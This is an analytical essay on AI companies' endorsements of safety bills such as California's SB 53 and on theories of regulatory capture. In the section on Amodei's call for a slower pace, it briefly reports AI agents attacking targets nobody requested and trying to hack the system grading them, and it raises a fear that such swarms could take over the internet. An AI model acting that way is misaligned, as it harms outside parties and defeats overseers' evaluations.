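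OpenAI pointed out that it had endorsed several bills in Congress, which it said would back the new US AI Safety Institute, widen access to research resources and pay for AI education. A developer gives up little by supporting bills like these, so its support is weak evidence of how it would treat a binding rule.

Elon Musk endorsed SB 1047 on 26 August, saying that it was "a tough call" and would upset some people, but that California should probably pass the bill (Fortune, 2024). Musk owned a frontier developer, xAI, so supporting the bill could have hurt his own business. But he wrote that he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years. In Letterie and Swank's terms, his leaning was already favourable, which made his support less surprising and therefore less informative. He also competed with OpenAI, and a legislator could not tell how much that mattered to him.

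The amendments won over few of the bill's other opponents. In a letter to the speaker of the California Assembly, Democrats on the US House science committee acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems" with the way the bill worked (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). In all, 165 companies and organisations registered opposition, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The bill nevertheless passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and then the Senate by 29 to 9 (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*), according to Wiener's office.

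Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill for reasons that Anthropic's assurance about compliance could not address. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a company was using its model in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about how AI was developing. A developer can report what a rule would cost it, but it has no special authority on whether the rule covers the right companies.

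Wiener called the criticisms contradictory because they implied that the bill went both too far and not far enough. He said he would have welcomed them while there was still time to change the bill. In the same statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the influence of a "deep pocketed tech industry". Newsom mentioned in his message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but the message does not show how much their lobbying influenced him.

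### How SB 53 lost its audits

The working group that Newsom set up after the veto reported in June 2025, and Wiener used its recommendations to rewrite SB 53. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* explained that the new bill, unlike SB 1047, did not make developers liable for harm their models caused. The bill was strongest in July, according to the San Francisco Public Press, and legislators weakened it on 29 August and again on 5 September.

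The final bill dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, although the working group had stressed independent evaluation. It also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the annual revenue at which the main duties apply from $100 million to $500 million. The July draft required a developer to report the theft of its model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, if the theft could create a safety risk. The final text requires a report only if somebody is hurt or killed. One change broadened the bill by lowering the number of deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe from 100 to 50.

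Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last amendments. Nobody has shown that the company traded its support for those amendments, though the timing might suggest it. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocates, safety experts and academics. He said that Anthropic had given technical help and that Wiener had also talked with TechNet, a trade group. When the newspaper asked who had made particular edits, Wiener's staff said they could not answer.

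The final text matches some of Anthropic's stated preferences but not others. When it endorsed the bill, Anthropic asked for future rules that would make developers disclose more about their tests and let regulators update requirements as the technology changed. The September amendments had just simplified the disclosures and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Anthropic may therefore have been unhappy with some of the cuts, although it gave up nothing by asking for stronger rules later. The 15-day deadline and the exclusion of contractors, among other provisions, match what it had wanted in 2024.

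### What the endorsement of SB 53 was worth

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The law protects employees in safety roles who report serious dangers. The San Francisco Public Press counted five companies that the law would regulate: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

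Anthropic acknowledged that these requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed, so by its own account the law would require little change from it at first. It argued that without a law, competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. On that view, Anthropic gave up some freedom to cut back its own programmes in return for a rule that stopped its rivals from cutting back theirs. It did not give up much, because a developer may rewrite its plan whenever it likes, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

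SB 53's lack of shared liability is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier position. In July 2024 Anthropic called shared liability after a catastrophe "the core of the proposal". In August it warned that if the law required only transparency, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. SB 53 goes further than that, because the state can fine a company for breaking its own plan, but the company still decides how demanding the plan will be. Anthropic's endorsement is therefore fairly good evidence that large developers can accept SB 53, but weak evidence that the law is strict enough.

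The endorsement helped the bill's sponsors politically. The Assembly's analysis lists more than fifty supporters, including unions, children's groups and privacy campaigners, but its section on arguments in support consists entirely of Anthropic's letter. Legislators could weigh the letter against the objections of the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which said that a $1 million fine for a paperwork error was excessive and that the law should also cover risky models from smaller companies. No other large developer publicly supported the bill. OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or international frameworks to count as compliance with state rules, and Google took no public position.

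It is much less clear that the endorsement changed the outcome. The Senate had already passed an earlier version by 37 votes to 0. The final votes were 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, according to LegiScan, but SB 1047 had also passed both chambers comfortably. Newsom was the one who had to change his mind, and SB 53 drew on a report he had commissioned, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out before he signed it. SB 53 was also much weaker than SB 1047. Nobody can separate the effect of Anthropic's support from the effects of these other changes.

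Among the advocates, the Center for AI Safety called SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047 in AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, defended it to the San Francisco Public Press as "evidence-generating policy". He argued that legislators do not yet know which harms AI will cause, and that disclosure will help them write better rules later.

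### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in the same year. The version awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision in September 2025 required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, including some events that had raised the risk of serious harm without yet causing any. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat offences. Unlike SB 53, it also let state officials read most of what companies redacted from their published safety plans.

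The RAISE Act shows that a legislature could pass tougher terms than California's in 2025, but it is a poor test of industry endorsements. Amodei's later claim that Anthropic helped pass it does not establish which version the company supported or what it asked for in return. A governor can also negotiate changes before signing. To conclude that Anthropic gave something up by endorsing the act, an observer would need a dated statement from the company and the bill's text on that date.

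### OpenAI and the Kids Online Safety Act

In May 2026 OpenAI endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill in Congress that would require social media companies and other online platforms to do more to protect children. Its sponsors treated the endorsement as an admission from the industry. In the announcement from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Blumenthal Announce OpenAI Endorsement of Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal said the endorsement added to the recognition "even by Big Tech itself" that Congress should pass the bill. He added that, increasingly, the bill's only opponents were Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and his lobbyists.

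Blumenthal's argument would be stronger if KOSA were aimed at OpenAI. The current version would require social media apps to let minors opt out of "addictive" features, according to Engadget's *OpenAI endorses the Kids Online Safety Act*, but OpenAI is best known for a chatbot. Engadget also noted that the company was facing many lawsuits over alleged safety lapses in ChatGPT, which gave it a reason to be seen supporting child safety. A company in that position might well back the bill whether it was good or bad, so its support is closer to the 55% case than the 75% one. Masnick (2026), in *OpenAI’s KOSA Endorsement Is Regulatory Capture With A Smiley Face*, made the more serious accusation of regulatory capture, but an endorsement alone does not establish capture in the strict sense.

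Fairplay, a non-profit that campaigns against marketing to children, welcomed OpenAI's support for KOSA but still criticized the company. In Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI’s Endorsement of KOSA* (2026), its director, Josh Golin, said the endorsement showed "just how much momentum" the bill had. He also said that the endorsement did nothing about the threats OpenAI's own products posed to children, and that Congress should listen to parents and advocates rather than technology companies. A month earlier, in Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), he had accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of offering "only half-measures".

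KOSA already had much of its momentum before OpenAI endorsed it. The Senate had passed a version in 2024, and the day before the endorsement Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible for the bill, had promised parents at a rally that he would move it forward. Fairplay therefore had little need to offer OpenAI anything in return. It could cite the company's support when pressing Congress and keep criticising ChatGPT. That would have been harder for Common Sense Media, which had joined OpenAI in January behind a single California ballot measure and needed the partnership to last.

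## What counts as capture and how it can be shown

Masnick accused OpenAI of regulatory capture for endorsing KOSA, and David Sacks suspected OpenAI and Anthropic of seeking it when they called for slower AI development. The accusation is easy to make because almost any rule suits some companies better than others. Scholars have argued for decades about what else a critic must show to prove capture.

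### From Stigler to a stricter test

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while barely supervising the railroads, and that as it aged it would adopt their view. Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that the letter shows only what one interested observer predicted.

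*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, is the classic statement of the idea. Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation and that it mainly benefits them. His examples included state limits on truck weights and licences for particular occupations. He told researchers to work out who gained and who lost from a policy, and to infer its real purpose from the result. Another economist, Roger Noll, saw a flaw in this method, which is that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. For instance, a law that requires AI developers to publish safety plans will suit a developer that already writes them, whoever proposed the law.

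Carpenter and Moss wanted a definition that someone could test. In theirs, capture occurs when regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry's interests, by the industry's own intent and action. A critic who alleges it should provide:

- an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to prove wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
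- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Neither a motive nor a bad result is enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss compare motive to a quarrel overheard between a father and son days before someone murders the father. The police may suspect the son, but the quarrel is not enough to convict him. *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, in The Regulatory Review, points out that laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence can also produce policies that favour one group. Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard will miss some real cases, because companies seldom document their intentions, but they think false diagnoses are far more common. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, the abolished regulator of American airlines, the nearest thing to a proven American case, yet they still find the evidence of the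 airlines' action and intent incomplete.

The public interest is the hardest part to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested checking whether an agency still follows the laws that Congress has passed. This test works for an agency, but not when companies are accused of shaping the law itself, as in California.

An accusation of capture over SB 53 would be plausible but incomplete. A critic could take the report of Governor Newsom's working group as an account of the public interest, and legislators moved away from it when they removed mandatory audits from the bill. But the last part of the charge fails without evidence of who asked for that change.

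The evidence that industry influenced the bill's text is weak for SB 53 but strong for SB 1047, because Anthropic requested changes in writing and legislators made many of them. It is harder to show that those changes hurt the public, since Anthropic and the bill's original supporters disagreed about whether they did. The governor then vetoed SB 1047, so it never became a law that anyone could have captured.

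Activists can also be captors. Carpenter and Moss note that activists may value a good such as safety more than the public does, and could bend rules in that direction. A company that accuses a safety group of capturing a legislature therefore needs the same evidence that the group would need to accuse the company of capture.

### Strong, weak and corrosive capture

Capture also comes in degrees. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it completely. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public still gains on balance. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured and that strong capture is much rarer. The distinction depends on outcomes, so capture would still be weak if officials served an industry wholeheartedly but the public gained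 overall.

Even if someone proved that AI companies got the audit requirement removed from SB 53, the law would still require developers to report incidents and follow their published plans. Unless those duties did more harm than good, the capture would be weak, and the sensible response would be to restore the requirement and keep the law.

A risk of weak capture does not justify opposing the creation of a regulator, because a weakly captured regulator is by definition better than none. Yet people often cite capture as a reason not to create one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes it among its reasons for opposing a central government regulator for AI, though it concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors.

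Deregulation can also result from capture. Stigler worried about rules that protect established companies from newcomers, which is also the concern behind the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory of alliances between moral campaigners and businesses that profit from the same rule. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. One method is pre-emption, which removes states' power to make their own rules on a matter. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal bank regulators exempted the lenders they supervised from state mortgage laws. The super PACs' campaigns against state AI laws would count as corrosive capture if they succeeded and left the public worse off.

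### Cultural capture

Most theories of capture assume that officials respond to material rewards, such as a better-paid job in the industry or campaign money for the politicians who oversee them. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes how officials can come to share an industry's outlook through identity, status and relationships, even when the industry offers them nothing.

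Identity matters because people trust members of their own group more, even when the group is arbitrary. When researchers sorted participants by a trivial attribute in experiments, the participants gave more money to their own group. Status also matters, even when it is arbitrary. In one experiment, researchers named some participants "stars" after a trivia quiz, in effect at random, and others then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Relationships matter because people care what those they meet regularly think of them. In a study of supermarkets, a cashier's productivity depended on the productivity of colleagues who worked behind her and could see her, but only if they often shared shifts.

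Kwak thinks all three favoured the banks before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Regulators and bank lobbyists were often the same people at different points in their careers. From 2009 to mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. Bankers were rich and glamorous, and Nobel-winning economists supported their theories. Banks also had enough staff to meet regulators regularly. In early 2011 the head of the agency that regulates derivatives estimated that large institutions or corporations accounted for more than 90% of its 475 meetings over the previous five months.

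A coalition could strengthen these influences, since an official who trusts a safety group may extend that trust to the group's industry partner, but this would be very hard to prove. Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody can show that cultural capture decided an outcome, because people always have several reasons for what they believe. Carpenter and Moss make no allowance for this difficulty. They count a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if companies deliberately brought it about for their own benefit and the public suffered. Kwak replies that officials should guard against these influences anyway, since rules against bribery don't stop them.

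### Lobbying, honest agreement and expertise

From the outside, capture can look like several ordinary parts of policymaking. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with AI policy specialists, treats some industry participation as desirable because companies know things that regulators need to know. It counts influence as capture only when the resulting policy harms the public interest.

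Cédric O, whom two of the specialists independently brought up, is a hard case for separating capture from lobbying. He was a senior French official with a reputation as a critic of the technology industry before he co-founded Mistral, a French AI developer, and lobbied to exempt it from requirements in the European Union's AI Act. His intentions and actions are not in doubt, and his change of side looks bad. But a company may legally ask for an exemption, and a defender could argue that Europe needs its own AI developers. To call an exemption capture, a critic would have to show that legislators granted it because of the lobbying and that Europeans lost more in safety than they gained.

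Capture is even harder to distinguish from honest agreement, as a dispute over credit cards shows. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over late fees that she said broke state law. During the case, the federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, so only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank based its card business, would apply. Twenty-five states backed Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won. Kwak finds the episode suspicious, but he allows that sparing banks fifty sets of state rules might have made credit cheaper, and that the regulator may just have read the statute that way. Officials who sincerely believed this would have made the same decision as captured ones. It is similarly hard to tell whether a member of Congress who votes to replace state AI laws with a federal one has been captured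 or sincerely agrees with the change.

Expertise is a difficult case because useful knowledge and a company's point of view often arrive together. Wei and colleagues report that companies can help pay for government posts, including technical posts in Congress. A company may do so because badly designed rules would hurt everyone. One interviewee said that offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to adopt "the most extreme" kinds of regulation. Their staff may recognise unworkable provisions, or they may have learned from the industry what to regard as unworkable. One test would be to give the same bill to equally qualified people with no industry funding and see whether they raised the same objections.

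### When a company steers advocates instead of officials

A company can also influence what an advocacy group asks for. This differs from capturing a regulator, because the group has no public power and may change its mind without harming anyone. It also differs from co-opting critics, which works by bringing them inside an organisation. A group could remain outside a company and still drop a demand in order to keep the company as a partner.

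In such a case, the group's own earlier positions can replace the public interest as the benchmark. A critic then has to show that the group moved towards its partner's position and that the partner caused the move. For example, Common Sense Media and OpenAI merged their proposals into one measure in January 2026. A critic would have to compare that measure with Common Sense Media's original proposal and find out who asked for each change. New evidence or a realistic view of what voters would accept might explain a change just as well.

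Wei and colleagues use the term "indirect capture" for a related process in which companies influence academics, journalists or auditors, who then influence policymakers. It counts as capture only if policy eventually changes for the worse. Companies can do this without changing anyone's mind since, as one interviewee pointed out, they can back people who already sincerely share their views. The same could happen among advocates. If companies fund or publicise the safety groups whose proposals they find tolerable, those groups may grow while stricter ones shrink, even though every advocate remains sincere. To detect this, an observer would have to look at which groups companies supported and which they did not, because comparing a single group's positions over time would not reveal it.

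### What experts saw in US policy

Wei and colleagues were the first to map capture in US AI policy from expert opinion. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, grant-makers, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, including a few in Europe and Britain. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

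| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influencing which problems and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or sharing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Officials deferring to people of higher standing | 7 |
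| Media capture | Influencing journalists or what they publish | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money and personal benefits | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |

Companies set the agenda in several ways. They told policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China. According to one interviewee, they drew attention to text and image generation, which left police and military uses out of the discussion. They also published their own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which some interviewees feared would set the terms for later laws. Wei and colleagues say agenda-setting is not always harmful.

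Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies, reliance on self-regulation, and duties that fall on the businesses using a model but not on its developer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) offers some theoretical support for the last concern. In its mathematical model, weak safety rules that apply only to the specialists who adapt a general-purpose system can make the final product less safe than no rules would, while suitable standards for both the developer and the specialists improve safety and performance. Other interviewees worried about poor enforcement, or about rules that served some goals at the expense of others. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to hold back competitors, although most public accusations of capture are about this.

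Most experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. They also named 14 different goals for regulation, which shows how hard it would be to agree on the account of the public interest that Carpenter and Moss require. The counts record the number of interviews in which a channel came up as important, not how much it changed any policy, and the list may have prompted some of the answers. The counts are also nearly three years old. Few interviewees stressed donations in early 2024, before the AI super PACs began operating, and one expected donations to matter more later.

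### Counting capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, give a longer list, with 27 mechanisms in five categories. It includes lobbying and bribery, but also disregarding existing laws, "hyping technologies" and "playing victim". They read 100 news articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms. The most common category was shaping knowledge or public debate, followed by evading the law or interpreting it contentiously. Forty-nine of the articles also contained an argument that served to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

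The team drew 25 of the 100 articles at random from a collection its experts had made of articles about capture. For the other 75, it searched Google News for coverage around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, kept only Reuters stories with relevant titles, and sampled from the 181 that remained. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. All 11 articles in which the team found no capture came from Reuters.

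Two people separately coded each of the 100 articles. Their initial codes matched exactly on 21 articles and did not overlap at all on 35. They then resolved their differences through discussion and dropped any instance on which they could not agree. This made the final list more consistent, but readers outside the team might still code the same articles quite differently.

Birhane and colleagues state that their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs". By Carpenter and Moss's standard, many of the 249 instances are only attempts at influence, since a company can hype its products and complain of unfair rules and still lose every vote. The study is most useful as a list of tactics to look for, and does not by itself establish their broader conclusion that policymakers should treat capture by AI companies as an emergency.

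### Evidence in public comments

One common theory is that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) looks for signs of this in the comments that US federal agencies invite before making rules or issuing guidance. It covers 40 dockets (the files for particular proposals or requests for information) and 2,664 substantial comments, and uses language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

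In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than any other group except individuals. Universities cited 2.4 times as many as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Businesses relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so companies may leave some of the detailed argument to the associations that represent them.

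These results complicate the claim that companies flood regulators with information, at least through this channel. Tran and colleagues excluded reports and articles attached to comments, which might contain much of that information. But only 165 submissions had more than one attachment, so they probably did not miss much. A more serious limit is that they counted citations and could not measure influence, because many of the proposals had not led to any rule. Earlier research they review found that businesses have disproportionate influence over final federal rules. If that holds for AI, the influence must come from something other than well-documented comments.

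In interviews by Wei and colleagues, nine interviewees described companies withholding information or choosing what to reveal, while only one mentioned information overload. OpenAI, for example, disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models. Researchers who study submitted comments cannot detect what a company left out. Disclosure requirements and access to models may therefore help advocates counter this kind of influence more than limits on what companies can submit.

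### How safety claims can weaken oversight

Safety is an especially risky subject for a coalition because the companies know the most about it. In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), Thomas Metcalf argues that rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources make AI particularly prone to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) draws on his argument to warn that legislators who rush to protect the public from a new technology may seek advice from the dominant companies, which have their own interests. On this view, an advocate's sincere alarm could help a company influence the law in its favor.

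Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge's *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) describes a more direct route. According to Tran and colleagues, it shows that technical claims about safety can divert oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. In *AI Safety* (2024), Deepak P. raises the related worry that talk of safety can give exploitative systems a "veneer of safety" and make their harms seem normal. For example, a product might pass every test for catastrophic misuse and still discriminate against job applicants.

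These arguments are about how capture could happen, and a claim that it happened in a particular AI safety case still has to meet the same test as any other allegation of capture. SB 53 can support either side, because it turned voluntary safety practices into legal duties but left each developer to write its own plan. To show capture, a critic would need evidence that legislators would otherwise have set stricter requirements and that the companies used their voluntary plans to dissuade them.

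## The argument that safety rules protect the leading companies

Many people who accuse AI companies of capture rely on an older theory about unlikely allies. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers in the United States both benefited from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the laws shut down their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists made the moral case in public while the bootleggers persuaded politicians in private, and a politician could serve both groups while claiming to act only on principle.

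Under Yandle's theory, an alliance of this kind should win more often than either group would alone. The Baptists also help enforce the law, since sellers can easily evade a ban that nobody cares about. Both groups end up satisfied, but the public may get a worse law than it could have had. A surtax on Sunday sales, for example, might reduce drinking as much as a ban and pay for alcoholism treatment instead of enriching bootleggers. Writers have applied the theory to many kinds of regulation, including clean air and tobacco rules, but nobody has tested it systematically.

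The allies need not conspire or even talk to each other. In a 2014 book, Yandle and the economist Adam Smith described some bootleggers who only borrow moral language, some who pursue the same law as the Baptists but work independently, and some who fund or promote the Baptists. Sometimes politicians organize the alliance.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). In his account, the Baptists sincerely feared AI, while the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. He suspected that people who earned a living by raising alarm about AI were bootleggers too. He cited as a precedent the reforms after the 2008 financial crisis, which were supposed to deal with "too big to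 fail" banks but left those banks larger.

In 2026 the venture capitalists David Sacks and Bill Gurley made a narrower version of the argument. According to Olson, both have repeatedly pointed out that a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could preserve their lead.

The general argument runs as follows:

1. The leading AI companies would gain from safety rules.
2. The rules would cost their rivals more than they cost the leaders.
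3. Safety advocates give the companies' demand moral cover.
4. Legislators should therefore discount the demand.

### What compliance costs large and small companies

Some costs of regulation are fixed, meaning a company pays about the same whatever its size. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to write a safety plan, hire staff to carry it out and pay for audits, at a total cost of $10 million a year. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance. A company with $50 million would spend 20% and might have to close. Critics are right that a law like this would protect the leading companies.

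Legislators can change the result by exempting smaller companies. The main duties in California's SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a threshold that legislators raised from $100 million during final negotiations. The table shows compliance costs as a share of revenue, still assuming that compliance costs $10 million a year.

| Company's annual revenue | No threshold | Threshold of $100 million | Threshold of $500 million |
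|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| $200 million | 5% | 0% if exempt, but this company pays 5% | 0% |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Under the higher threshold, no company would pay more than 2% of its revenue, compared with up to 10% under the lower one. The leaders' costs are the same in every column, so raising the threshold helped their smaller rivals.

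A revenue threshold can discourage companies from growing past it. A company with $490 million in revenue that won another $20 million of business would cross SB 53's $500 million threshold and take on $10 million in new costs, so it might prefer to stay below it. If stricter rules raised the cost of compliance to $100 million a year, a company just above the threshold would spend about 20% of its revenue on compliance, and legislators would need a much higher threshold to prevent that.

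SB 53's threshold for the computing used in training also excludes the many start-ups that adapt existing models or train small ones. As computing gets cheaper, more small companies will be able to exceed a fixed threshold, but the revenue threshold would still exempt them from the main duties.

### Why open models are different

Exemptions for small companies do less to protect the makers and users of open models. Developers of open models publish the weights, so anyone can download, alter and run the models on their own computers, while developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access.

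A law that required developers to publish a safety plan would treat open and closed developers alike. But a law that required them to monitor how customers use a model, or to withdraw it if it proved dangerous, would amount to a ban on open release. A closed developer could comply by spending money, whereas an open developer cannot see what people do with their copies or take them back, however much it spends. The law would also hurt a start-up too small for it to cover if the start-up had built its product on a larger company's open model.

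Closed developers would probably gain customers from such a ban. Olson reports that Chinese start-ups made most of the best open models, and that some American companies use them to save money and protect themselves against competition from frontier developers. He thinks an attempt to control AI could lead to restrictions on Chinese models, which many American businesses would resist. Executives including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have embraced open models.

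The claim that safety rules burden rivals more than the leading companies is strongest for restrictions on open models, because developers cannot recall an open model after releasing it. But this is also the main safety objection to releasing a dangerous model openly. A legislator cannot judge whether a particular open model is dangerous enough to justify a restriction from the fact that Anthropic or OpenAI would profit from it.

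### Amodei's call for a slower pace

In September 2026 Dario Amodei made a proposal that could affect competition more than any safety plan. The idea already had support within the industry. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The signers wanted governments and companies to have the option of slowing down, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

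Amodei went further in September, writing that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His first reason was that progress had accelerated since the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

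His plan had three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company. Anthropic committed to this at once and wanted governments to require it of the others. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

The heads of the other leading companies responded warmly but briefly. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through, according to Berkowitz. None of these replies committed a company to a particular limit.

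The essay lends some support to the charge that the leaders would gain. Amodei argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A company that slowed down alone could lose customers to its rivals. If all the companies slowed down together, it would avoid that loss, but its rivals would also lose a chance to overtake it.

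Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on the kind of limit. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another, and a rule halves the speed at which both improve their models. The follower would need a year to reach the leader's present level, so the leader's advantage would last longer. If the rule instead capped models at the leader's present level, the leader would have to stop while the follower kept going and caught up in six months. Sacks and Gurley's objection therefore applies to a rule that slows both companies equally, but not to a cap.

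On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, accept tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would pace progress at the frontier. Sacks and Gurley's objection could apply to these principles too, depending on how legislators wrote the limits. Amodei also acknowledged a tension in Anthropic's strategy. He believes that a leading company can do more to pull others towards safe practices, but that it also accelerates the field by staying ahead.

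### Whether the companies would really gain

Investors did not welcome the September proposal. Global markets fell on the Monday after Amodei's essay, as Olson reported. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Later that month, the company halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. These were costs, at least in the short term. Anthropic, by contrast, went ahead with its share offering. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thought Amodei's concern was genuine but objected that he was "not worried enough to delay going public".

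A company may also support a rule that would hurt it in order to avoid a worse one. Berkowitz suggested that endorsing restraint might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Every frontier developer would prefer Amodei's plan to Sanders's, but it might still leave them considerably worse off than no law would. Critics who say that the companies would gain need to specify which alternative they are comparing the plan with.

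The leading companies may not all gain equally. Karpf argued that Amodei consistently asks for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring every company to adopt the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. This is plausible for risk assessments and embedded evaluators, since Anthropic would have to change less than a rival starting from nothing. This advantage might also help explain why Amodei's November proposals met what Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, called a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. If the proposals would protect all the leading companies, more of them would probably be enthusiastic.

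### Permission to coordinate

Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, complicated Amodei's second step. Customers could sue four car makers that agreed to release fewer new models, and an agreement between AI developers to slow down looks similar. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would require government support.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported on 20 September that four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI in breach of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's comment that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The suit does not establish that an agreement existed,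 since several executives could each decide independently that slowing down is wise.

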